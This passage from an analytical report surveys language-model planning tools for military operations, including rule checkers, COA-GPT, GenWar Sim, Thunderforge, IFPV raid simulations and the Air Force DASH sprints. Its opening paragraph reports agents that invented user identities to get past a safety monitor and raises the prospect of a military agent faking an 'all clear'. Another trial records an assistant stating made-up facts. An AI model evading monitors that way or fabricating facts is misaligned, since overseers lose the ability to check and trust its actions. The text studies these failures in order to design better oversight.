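Blocking actions without offering an alternative can work badly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of customer-service agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some invented user identities to get past the checks. The study used two small models and nobody has replicated it. A military agent might similarly invent an "all clear", so the monitor should take that report from the engineers and never from the agent.

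Software can hold back a movement order until the engineers' report arrives, but once a unit is in the field, the software can mostly only warn. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a monitor of this kind for battalions and smaller units, with mission types drawn from Army field manuals. The monitor could check whether a unit had reached its destination, but it gave no warning when casualties put a mission at risk.

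### Which military rules fit

Temporal logic suits rules about observable events:

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The brigade crosses only after the battalion takes the bridge | ¬brigade_crossing W bridge_taken |
| Timing | Leave the blast area within two minutes of lighting the fuse | G (lit → (out ∨ X out ∨ X X out)) |
| Zone | Never enter the minefield | G ¬in_minefield |
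| Authority | No firing until brigade approves | ¬firing W approved |

The timing formula works only if each step lasts one minute, because LTL formulas refer to steps rather than clock time. The authority formula allows unlimited firing after a single approval, so a staff would need a separate approval for each target.

Many such rules recur, and *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) collects templates for them. Schön and colleagues built a small translator that picks from a list of templates instead of writing formulas freely. It translated 95% of the mine rover's commands correctly, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5.5, and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A unit with no network connection could use something similar if the list covers its rules.

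Air combat objectives can also be written as formal rules. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) infers such rules from recorded missions, including a 25% limit on friendly losses and a ban on losing any strike aircraft. Because pilots in successful missions often shot down every hostile aircraft, it also infers that they had to, though the mission didn't seem to require it.

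LTL is less suited to expressing preferences. It can specify that a force must destroy targets 1 and 3 or targets 2 and 3, but it doesn't express which option is best, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out about a mission of this kind.

Long legal texts are even harder to translate. Saha and colleagues gave four model-based translators sentences averaging 9 words, and the translations agreed in meaning 87% of the time. For sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, they agreed 25% of the time. Short words like "then" can also be ambiguous. "First secure the ridge, then move to the village" may or may not forbid a patrol from entering the village before the ridge is secure. Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, are probably more like the driving law than the short sentences.

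A model checker cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A formula such as G (strike → ¬excessive) is easy to write, but someone has to decide whether "excessive" is true, which is the hard part. If a language model fills in the value, the model checker will treat its guess as a fact. A staff can instead check an authority rule that forbids a strike until a named commander has recorded a proportionality judgement for that target. The checker can then confirm that the plan places the judgement before the strike, but not that the judgement is right.

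## Trying plans in a simulator: COA-GPT, GenWar Sim and Thunderforge

A plan can follow every rule in the order and still fail. In the bridge mission, no rule determines whether the 300 soldiers left alone for seven hours will still hold the bridge when the rest of the battalion arrives. A simulator can estimate this by moving the units as the plan directs, modeling their weapons and sensors, and simulating the enemy's actions.

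### An estimate, not a proof

Suppose the staff simulates those seven hours. Hits and sightings depend partly on chance, so the staff runs the plan 100 times, and the soldiers hold the bridge in 80 of the runs. If p is the share of successful runs and n is the number of runs, the margin of error is about

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is 8 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it would be less than one.

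Extra runs reduce only random error. The staff assumed that one enemy platoon guards the bridge. If a company, about three times as large, is waiting in the next village, the real chance of holding the bridge might be 30%, but 10,000 runs would still give an estimate of about 80%.

A simulator's approval is therefore less reliable than a rule checker's. A movement-time critic with the right distances never passes a late convoy, but a simulator can pass a plan that would fail in reality even when all the facts the staff entered are correct, because someone had to guess how the enemy would react.

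A simulator can expose problems that nobody wrote a rule about. Suppose a supply convoy sets out for a bridge at 23:00 while empty trucks are returning on the same road. The road has nowhere to pull off, so the two convoys block each other. A rule checker catches this only if someone wrote a rule about convoys meeting, but a simulator that models the width of the road will produce the traffic jam without one.

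### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 write courses of action and then played them out in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The US Army Research Laboratory, where both researchers work, had built a custom map and changed the units' speed, range and damage to resemble those of real units. Siege tanks, for example, stood in for Abrams tanks.

In the scenario, Operation TigerClaw, a US task force has to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion on the far side. The task force has 16 units, nine of them armoured. The enemy has 17, mostly mechanised infantry. The system works in five steps:

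1. A prompt describes the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.
2. The prompt also includes some doctrine, a short passage that names six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.
3. The model returns a course of action in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It contains a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit.
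4. A person sees the plan as arrows on a map and types any changes, and the model rewrites it.
5. Once the person approves the plan, the game plays it out several times and records the score and the losses on both sides.

The model can choose between two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight whatever it meets on the way, and the other sends it after a particular enemy unit. With a shortened unit number, an entry might look like this:

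```
{"unit_id": 7, "unit_type": "Armor",
 "position": {"x": 12.0, "y": 203.0},
 "command": "attack_move_unit(7, 200, 89)"}
```

Armoured unit 7 will drive to Objective Lion and keep to that command for the whole battle.

Because the format is fixed, a short script could check that every unit has a command and that each command has the right unit number. It would have caught an error in the example the researchers gave the model to copy, where the command for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's number.

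The model must also explain in its summary why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening tests. This self-assessment has the weaknesses described earlier. The experiment's prompt also asked for only one course of action, so the model had no alternative to distinguish it from.

Unlike the critics in LLM-Modulo, the simulator in COA-GPT runs only after a person has approved the plan, and its results do not go back to the model. A commander could read the results and ask for changes, but the experiment didn't test this.

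#### What the 2024 experiment found

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with agents that earlier researchers had trained on the same scenario by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The strongest agent needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times.

Without any human feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the trained agents. A version that also received a satellite image with the units marked on it only matched the agents. Human feedback raised the average score and made scores more consistent. The best version came within 3.4% of the human expert, even though the expert could redirect units throughout the battle and COA-GPT gave each unit only one command at the start.

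Much of the planning came from the researchers' feedback, however. To keep the comparison consistent, they gave every plan the same two instructions. The first sent both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to one bridge and had all the other units split into two groups and advance on the enemy's artillery. Together, the instructions gave all 16 units a task, so the model had little to decide except which units went in which group. Kambhampati and colleagues had warned that a person who keeps prompting a model ends up doing the planning. The scores without feedback are therefore the better measure of the model.

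The results come from a small sample. Each version generated five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, most of the variation came from differences between the plans, so the 50 runs give little more information than running each plan once would.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the trained agents or the human did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because its units couldn't adapt during the battle. Other gains can offset these losses in the score, which awards 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducts 10 for each friendly unit lost. A plan that gets all 16 units across would score 250 if it destroyed 17 enemy units and lost eight, or if it destroyed nine and lost none, though few commanders would see these results as equally good. The score as described also awards no points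 for taking Objective Lion, which is the mission.

The enemy was easy to plan against because it moved to fixed positions at three crossings and opened fire when US units came into range, while its aviation flew a fixed patrol route. A plan that beats this enemy may fail against one that notices where the attack is coming from and moves its reserves. Goecks and Waytowich name a more realistic opponent as future work, and the experiments in the next section use an opponent that adapts.

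A current model would probably write better plans than GPT-4, which is now old. But the test would still use a passive enemy and weigh friendly and enemy losses equally, so a higher score would be weaker evidence of good planning than it seems.

#### The 2026 field experiment

Two years later, the Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, which ran from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the exercise as the Army's largest experiment. By then COA-GPT had become a testbed in which researchers could swap components, such as the language model, without rebuilding the system.

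The main addition was a way to draw on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, called communicating intent to machines across a distributed team a major scientific hurdle. Drawing should help with a weakness Schroder and colleagues found in their battalion planner, which handled graphics poorly. An officer who draws an arrow over a bridge has specified which bridge, but the system could still misread what the arrow means, for instance by treating a feint as the main attack.

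The Army wrote that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its announcement came out a week into the exercise and contains no results, such as how long soldiers took with and without the system, how many plans they rejected, or how often the system misread a drawing. It also doesn't mention a simulator, so it is unclear whether anything tested the plans before soldiers compared them. The 2024 result is still the only measured evidence here about the quality of COA-GPT's plans, and it comes from one scenario with an older model.

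### GenWar Sim

Real military simulators are much harder to use than StarCraft II. AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is one of the most common in the US. It models aircraft, missiles, sensors and other systems in air, land and sea battles. To test an idea, an analyst normally writes down how each platform should behave, codes that into AFSIM, runs the simulation and studies the output. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* reports that setting up a scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more. Kelly Diaz, a manager at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), took a week of AFSIM training and still couldn't use it.

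In APL's GenWar Sim, a user describes in plain English what to simulate, a language model turns the description into inputs for the simulator AFSIM within minutes, and AFSIM calculates what happens. This is the LLM+P design described earlier with a simulator in place of the planner, so the language model affects the result only through the inputs it writes.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes an early test in which the team built a hypothetical conflict with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a language model. The team has since set up a new scenario in less than two weeks. The translation takes only minutes, but setting up a scenario presumably takes much longer because it also needs forces, terrain and data.

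#### What checks the translation

Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at APL, told Breaking Defense that the simulator makes the AI "only do things that follow the laws of physics". If the model tries to land 16 aircraft on the moon, AFSIM will reject the input. This is a real safeguard, but it covers only some of the ways a translation can go wrong. Suppose an officer types "have four fighters protect the tanker":

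| The model's input | What AFSIM does |
|---|---|
| Uses a command that AFSIM doesn't have | Rejects it |
| Has the fighters fly at a speed they can't reach | Rejects it, or limits the speed, if the aircraft's data are right |
| Sends two fighters instead of four | Runs it |
| Has the fighters protect the wrong tanker | Runs it |
| Tells the fighters to hold fire until the enemy shoots first | Runs it |

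The last three runs are physically possible, and AFSIM returns a plausible result for each, but the officer learns how a different plan would have performed.

The fifth input differs from the others because the officer never said when to fire. A simulator needs many details that a spoken order leaves out, such as altitudes, spacing, radar use and the enemy's tactics. Either the model fills these in or the system uses default values, and these choices can determine who wins. A user who gets a result in minutes may not know that the system made them, whereas an analyst who spends a month coding a scenario has to think about each one.

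Johns Hopkins APL's descriptions of GenWar Sim do not mention asking the user to confirm the translated scenario, and they give no error rate for the translation. APL's *GenWar Sim* says that even novices can use the tool to explore courses of action, but novices are the least likely to notice that an enemy missile has the wrong range. A fairly easy improvement would be to list every value the model chose without the user's instruction, starting with those that change the result most. The program could rank the values by varying each one and rerunning the simulation.

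A simulator is also little help in predicting decisions. It can calculate whether a missile can reach a tanker, but not whether the enemy commander would risk firing it. Johns Hopkins APL plans to let AI players in GenWar Sim propose and test their own moves, and an AI player could also play the enemy. If the same language model drafts the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same counterattack in both roles, making the plan look safer than it is.

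APL's other wargaming tool, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), works without a physics simulation. Language models play policymakers, foreign leaders and even the umpire. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, said that when models play every part, the game "loves to go off the rails". APL values SAGE for brainstorming, where a strange outcome does little harm.

### Do people notice the errors?

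If the simulator will run a wrong scenario, only the person watching can catch the mistake. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that gives some evidence on how well people can monitor a planning assistant and a simulation together. The researchers worked with Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, and used a simulator made by CAE, which employs most of them. They chose OpenAI's models partly because of COA-GPT's results.

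Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each played with and without the assistant, once with five threats in ten minutes and once with 14. One of the assistant's models wrote an overall plan, a second turned it into suggested next steps as events unfolded, and a third answered questions. The participants decided what to do and gave the orders themselves.

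| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, 5 threats | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, 14 threats | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved, 5 threats | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Threats resolved, 14 threats | 42.1% | 41.4% |

Only the drop from 83.6% to 67.1% was statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and watched the simulation about 25% less than they did without the assistant, which may explain the drop.

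Most of the assistant's suggestions were sensible, but it also made things up. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map shows water, and told a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. The simulator would have exposed the second error as soon as the user tried to send another armed unit, but it could not correct the first because it did not receive the assistant's statements to check.

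The trial didn't measure whether participants noticed these errors. Price and colleagues found them by going through the logs afterwards. Participants asked about one substantive question per session on average, which suggests they did little to test the advice. They also rated the assistant less trustworthy when they were busy, but this doesn't show that they spotted particular mistakes.

The participants were novices doing a simple task with prototype software that had a text-heavy display. Trained officers with a better interface would probably do better. The finding about attention is still relevant to any design that relies on a person to catch a bad input, because checking the assistant takes time away from watching the battle, and participants had the least time to spare when there were many threats.

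### Thunderforge

Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. Anduril, a defence company, is connecting its modelling and simulation system to Scale AI's language-model software, and Microsoft supplies language models. Thunderforge would run far more simulations than anyone could watch. Its first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) noted that the contract's value was not public.

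These commands plan for whole theatres of war. DefenseScoop (2025) listed the intended work as drafting operations plans and orders, wargaming courses of action automatically, and comparing their advantages and risks. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which urges NATO's European members to adopt such systems, describes how the simulation part should work:

1. A planner asks for a simulation in plain language.
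2. An AI agent sets it up and starts it.
3. The agent retrieves and analyses the results.
4. The agent changes some variables and runs the simulation again, perhaps thousands of times.
5. The planner receives the courses of action with the highest simulated chance of success.

Scale AI points out that wargaming and simulation are often the first steps staffs drop in a crisis, because they take days or weeks. If agents can do them in hours, staffs can check their plans when they are most likely to make mistakes, which is a good argument for this approach.

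But the agent also adds steps that can go wrong: translating the request, interpreting the output, deciding what to vary and summarising the findings. Only the simulation run is conventional software. If the agent mistakes the enemy's losses for friendly ones, it may recommend the wrong plan even after thousands of correct runs.

The best score among many simulated plans also overstates how good that plan is. Suppose agents write 1,000 courses of action that each have a 50% chance of success, and the simulator runs each one 100 times. Through luck alone, the top plan will succeed in about 66 of its runs. A staff can remove this error by scoring the top plan on new runs with fresh random numbers.

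Flaws in the simulator are harder to remove. If it underestimates how long a river crossing takes under fire, plans that depend on fast crossings will rank too high, and rerunning them will repeat the error. The more plans the agents try, the more likely they are to find one that succeeds only because of a flaw. Testing the leading plans in a second simulator, or against a very different enemy, would help. Scale AI calls the resulting plans "pre-validated", which is too strong for plans that have succeeded only in simulation.

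There is little evidence that Thunderforge works this way. *The Agentic Coalition* says AI agents are already proven in US pilot projects, but it also says the planning systems are being developed and tested, and it leaves operational evidence to later papers. Elsewhere, Scale AI has written that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, which describes a plan.

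### Where the 36% comes from

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the news site Newsroom America, attributes to Breaking Defense the widely circulated finding that planning teams using AI completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It also describes a new Scale AI eBook about Thunderforge. The eBook's download page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which Defense One hosts as sponsored content, repeats the 36% figure.

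*Media Monitor* applies the 36% to mission analysis, while the download page applies it to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole, which would be a much larger saving. If a staff spends five of its 15 planning hours on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36% saves 1.8 hours, or 12% of the total. The saving is smaller still if "36% faster" means that teams worked at 1.36 times the normal speed, since that cuts the time by only 26%.

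Scale AI has a commercial interest in the broader claim, because it leads Thunderforge and wants to sell planning agents to other governments. The number could still be accurate, and a test by an outside organisation would be better evidence than the company's own, but *Media Monitor* identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". Neither page gives the number of teams, their software, the planning problem or the grading method, so a reader can't tell whether the result would hold for another staff.

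Even if the number is right, it measures only speed and overall judged quality, not how many constraints the teams missed or how many invented facts they accepted. The average grade can be good despite one serious omission. The Air Force trials described later are more useful on this point because they counted the valid plans.

The 36% figure also can't show whether simulation improves plans, because it is for mission analysis, which comes before a staff has any course of action to simulate.

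## A rule checker and a simulated opponent: the IFPV experiments

The enemy in COA-GPT's test followed a script. In May 2026, researchers at Zhengzhou University in China described IFPV, which uses a rule checker to look for mistakes in a plan, then tests the plan against an opponent that predicts where aircraft are heading and moves to stop them. The researchers also ran the same plans against several opponents, which shows how much a plan's score depends on the opponent.

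### From a commander's intent to a timed plan

The mission is an air raid. Bombers have to destroy a command centre while fighters escort them and attack the surrounding air defences, which include long-range and short-range weapons, mobile units and patrolling aircraft. IFPV writes the plan in four stages:

1. An agent called Pathfinder looks for routes that reach the target and avoid the worst threats.
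2. A second agent, Analyst, runs a quick simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.
3. A third, Planner, uses the routes and estimates to write a timed list of actions for every aircraft, such as flying to a point, launching a missile or attacking an air-defence site.
4. The rule checker tests the plan's resources, timing and action logic. If it finds a violation, it sends the details back to Planner, which repairs that part of the plan.

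The last stage is a retry loop like LLM-Modulo's. Suppose a plan has a bomber launch three missiles when it carries two, or launch at second 8 from a point it reaches at second 10. A rule checker can catch both errors, but it can't predict whether the bomber will still be flying at second 10.

A model that simulates its own plan may not find out whether it will work either. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, had twelve language models play Chinese chess from 119 positions in which they could force checkmate. The models could try out moves on a copy of the board, but they had to supply the opponent's replies themselves. In 49.3% of the comparable cases, the real opponent, a strong chess program, replied differently from how the model had assumed. When the models opened with the recommended move, they won only 13.9% of the time.

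### The simulated raid

IFPV's simulator, called ACTS, moves the aircraft and defenders over a flat map and uses random numbers to decide which shots hit. A weapon's chance of hitting a target at distance d is

p × (α + β(1 − d/R))

where p is the weapon's basic hit probability, R is its maximum range, and α and β are constants that add up to 1. Beyond R the chance is zero. When a fighter attacks an air-defence site, the site fires more slowly and less accurately for a while.

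Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site fires once a second, with p = 0.8, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and a bomber spends four seconds at half the maximum range. Each shot has a 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 64% chance of hitting. If one hit destroys the bomber, it survives four shots about 2% of the time (0.36⁴). If a fighter attacks the site just beforehand and halves both its rate of fire and its accuracy, the bomber faces two shots at 32% each and survives 46% of the time (0.68²). Both plans could pass the rule checker, but the simulator shows how much the bomber's survival depends on the fighter's timing.

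The opponent is Qwen3-8B, a small open language model that the researchers trained on recorded ACTS battles to predict how units will move. Its training penalised errors about bombers more than errors about fighters. On a 260 by 160 map, its predictions were off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.95 for the best of seven general models without this training. During a raid, it takes the battle so far as input and outputs the defenders' next moves.

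The researchers didn't let the attacking side change its plan during the raid, so that the result would measure the plan itself. If software could steer the bombers around surprises, a high score might reflect good steering rather than good planning.

This rule makes the test harsher than a real raid, in which crews could turn away from an unexpected site. It also favours plans that work unchanged over plans that are easy to change, though a commander may prefer the latter. The opponent has another advantage because its input includes every unit's position, health and ammunition, while real defenders have only sensor data and intelligence reports.

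### What the full system gained

The researchers compared plans from IFPV's agents with plans from four general models, all against the trained opponent:

| Who wrote the plans | Success, easy raids | Success, difficult raids | Average | Aircraft lost per raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV's agents | 62% | 60% | 61% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 51% | 49% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 53% | 49% | 1.36 |
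| GLM-5 | 27% | 0% | 13% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4% | 1% | 3% | 2.29 |

IFPV's agents beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 12 percentage points, though they lost slightly more aircraft. If each average covers about 150 raids, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the lead is probably real but could be small. The raids labelled difficult had denser defences, yet Gemini and DeepSeek did better on them than on the easy ones, so the labels may not reflect how hard the raids were.

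The researchers removed the agents one at a time to see which ones mattered. For this experiment, they used a simpler opponent, No_Brain, which has no model for predicting movements.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| One model writes the plan in one step | 72% |
| Without Pathfinder | 65% |
| Without Analyst | 77% |
| Without Planner | 73% |
| All three agents | 86% |

IFPV's headline gain of 19.4% in mission success is the relative increase from 72% to 86%. Those rates were measured against the simplest opponent, not the trained one that the researchers recommend for testing plans.

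None of these versions removes only the rule checker. The one-step version presumably had no checker, so the 14-point gain would combine the effects of the checker and the three agents. The results also don't include how many plans the checker rejected or how many repairs succeeded, so its contribution is unknown. Running the full system without the checker would be an easy way to measure it.

### The same plans against three opponents

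The researchers also kept the plans fixed and varied the opponent, using No_Brain, GLM-5 (a general language model choosing the defenders' moves) and the trained opponent. They didn't run GLM-5 against its own plans, to avoid self-evaluation. The table shows how often the plans succeeded.

| Who wrote the plans | Raids | Against No_Brain | Against GLM-5 | Against the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
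| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | Easy | 28% | – | 27% |
| GLM-5 | Difficult | 0% | – | 0% |

Qwen's plans for the easy raids succeeded 67% of the time against GLM-5 and 4% against the trained opponent. A staff that tested plans only against GLM-5 might have approved plans that almost always fail against a better defence. It would also have picked Qwen over DeepSeek to plan the easy raids, although DeepSeek's plans did far better against both of the other opponents.

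But Qwen's plans scored only 7% against No_Brain, nearly as low as against the trained opponent, so the gap between 67% and 4% mostly shows that GLM-5 defended poorly. In five of the six comparisons, plans did better against GLM-5 than against No_Brain, and the sixth was a tie. GLM-5 may not have understood how aircraft move in this simulator. In the prediction test, GLM-4-9B, an older and smaller model from the same family, had the largest average error.

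The 67% also seems to come from only three raids. For Qwen's plans against GLM-5, the success rates and the average losses, hits and shots are all multiples of one third, whereas the 4% and 1% fit 75 raids. GLM-5 was almost certainly the weaker defender, because a plan with a 4% chance of success would succeed at least twice in three raids only about one time in 200. But two successes in three raids are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, so it is unclear how much weaker GLM-5 was.

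The trained opponent's advantage over No_Brain is smaller than the researchers' summary suggests. They report that it raised the average share of failed raids by 31.8% compared with "a traditional rule-based validator". If that means No_Brain, the table shows a rise from 66% to 72%, a relative increase of 8%. The four models also rank in the same order against both opponents, on both the easy and the difficult raids.

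On the difficult raids, Gemini's plans lost an average of 0.13 aircraft against No_Brain, the simplest opponent, and 0.96 against the trained opponent, while their success rate fell only from 55% to 51%. A commander would want to know about the higher losses before approving a raid, and testing against No_Brain alone would not have revealed them.

### Strict opponents and good judges

The researchers treat a lower success rate as a sign of better testing, but an unbeatable opponent would defeat every plan without helping a staff tell good plans from bad ones.

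Another experiment tested seven plans against an opponent with no predictive model, one whose model had ordinary training, and one whose model was trained with extra weight on bombers. IFPV uses the last version.

| Plan | No predictive model | Ordinary training | Extra weight on bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | 60% |
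| 5 | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |
| Average | 71% | 70% | 60% |

Ordinary training barely changed the average success rate, but it raised Plan 1's by 28 percentage points and cut Plan 3's by 34. The researchers suspect that decoys misled the opponent trained this way. It predicted movements more accurately than any of the general models, but this did not make it a good defender. Some of the variation may also be luck, because the percentages in that column are consistent with only ten raids per plan.

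An average can hide changes like these in other kinds of judging too. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied 378 player actions in a crisis exercise with an AI referee, keeping the dice rolls the same while changing how the referee ruled. Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four AI judges reversed 40 outcomes, but total successes changed by only eight. A staff choosing one plan out of seven needs the individual verdicts to be right, because the average doesn't help it choose.

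The researchers also compared how a language model that read seven plans, human experts and the simulation ranked them. The experts' ranking matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two plans, which is encouraging if they hadn't already seen the simulation results. The language model's ranking differed more from the simulation's, and it placed the simulation's fourth-ranked plan sixth.

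Plan 7 ranked last in the simulation because it flew into crossfire and failed, yet it has the highest success rate against the trained opponent in the table above. Either the two experiments numbered their plans differently, or the ranking is based on something other than the success rate, such as losses or the result of a single raid.

A staff can make a simulated opponent tougher without training it by generating several enemy responses and using the best one. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, kept one plan fixed in each of 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92% of the time against one randomly generated response and 82% against the best of eight. The test is small, a formula decides who wins, and no language model wrote the plans. But a staff using this method can report how many responses it generated for the enemy, whereas the search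 behind a trained opponent is harder to describe.

### What the simulator can't confirm

ACTS is a two-dimensional simulator, and each raid lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. It does not model altitude, a large omission for air raids because flying low can hide an aircraft from radar. All the raids use the same map layout, with either sparse or dense defences. By comparison, *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform with 225 scenarios and records of more than 400,000 battles, many involving human players. Testing IFPV against opponents drawn from records like these would show whether its plans work against people and on other maps.

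The trained opponent learned from ACTS battles, and ACTS also decides whether a plan succeeds. If ACTS exaggerates how much a fighter's attack disrupts an air-defence site, plans that rely on such attacks would score too well, and the opponent would have learned to defend against attacks with that exaggerated effect.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has rules for simulations that replace live data in weapons testing. Its *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build or train it. It also requires estimates of random error and of systematic error, which extra runs don't reduce. A separate DoD instruction (2024) gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on how the department's simulations represent foreign forces. These rules don't apply to a university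 experiment in China, but they are a reasonable standard for anyone who wants to use such a system on real plans. IFPV's tests compare the trained opponent's predictions only with other ACTS battles, and they run its plans only against defences in ACTS.

Robotics researchers can directly make the missing comparison between simulated and real results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) ran the same robot control programs in a simulator and in the real world, from 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. Programs scored slightly higher in the simulator, but those that did better there also tended to do better in reality.

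An air force can't fly a real bombing raid 75 times to check ACTS, but it could compare it with a more detailed simulator such as AFSIM, and compare parts of ACTS, such as hit rates at different distances, with data from firing ranges. If the plans that did better in ACTS also did better in those tests, a staff could use ACTS to choose between plans, even though a 61% success rate in ACTS would not mean a 61% chance of success in a real raid.

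## When valid plans are counted: the Air Force DASH experiments

IFPV's tests measured how well plans performed in simulated raids. A staff choosing a planning tool also needs to know what share of its plans could work at all. The best public figures on this come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas.

The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. Software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force watch them handle a simulated battle, write tools to help them, and then let them try the tools. The Air Force keeps the sprints unclassified because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months.

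DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how the Air Force chooses the tasks. It has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and each decision feeds the next. The 2025 sprints covered three of the 13:

| Sprint | Decision | With the tools | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | What to do about an object, such as strike, rescue or resupply it | Three times as many valid solutions | Baseline |
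| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapons and aircraft to use against a target | Ten options in about eight seconds | Three options in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Which supporting forces, routes and timings to add | Best tool: 97% valid, in under a minute | 48% valid, in about 19 minutes |

Most of these figures come from Air Force officials and from press releases by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that in DASH-1 decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools, and that the tools made about as many errors as people did. The battle managers always worked without the tools first and then used them on similar scenarios, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

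### What kind of software it was

For most of the tools, nobody outside the experiments knows whether they used language models, optimisation or hand-written rules. The calls for proposals left the method open. The U.S. Air Force's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), for example, asks for "many different AI/automation approaches".

| Sprint | What is public about the method |
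|---|---|
| DASH-1 | One company, Raft, used AI agents and language models. Press coverage describes the tools in general as "agentic" |
| DASH-2 | Officials refer to "algorithms" and "AI-enabled" services. The companies are anonymous |
| DASH-3 | Officials discuss the risks of language models but don't identify which tools used them |

Raft says its software combined "limited and large language models" with agents that processed simulated radar, chat and voice traffic. The company reports that the software had a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations, a narrower task than writing a course of action. In an interview for Warrior Maven's *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the sprints, mentioned large language models and agentic workflows when looking back on 2025 but did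 not link them to particular tools or results.

The DASH figures therefore can't show whether a language model paired with a solver beats a language model alone. The tool that scored 97% might be an optimiser with no language model in it, a language model with a rule checker, or something else. The results are still useful because they show the problems experienced people find in the output of a quickly built planning tool.

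### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In DASH-2, a tool received an order to destroy a target and had to return a ranked list of ways to do it. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a complicated task may need two aircraft carrying different weapons, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The options also included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, which many of the battle managers had not trained with.

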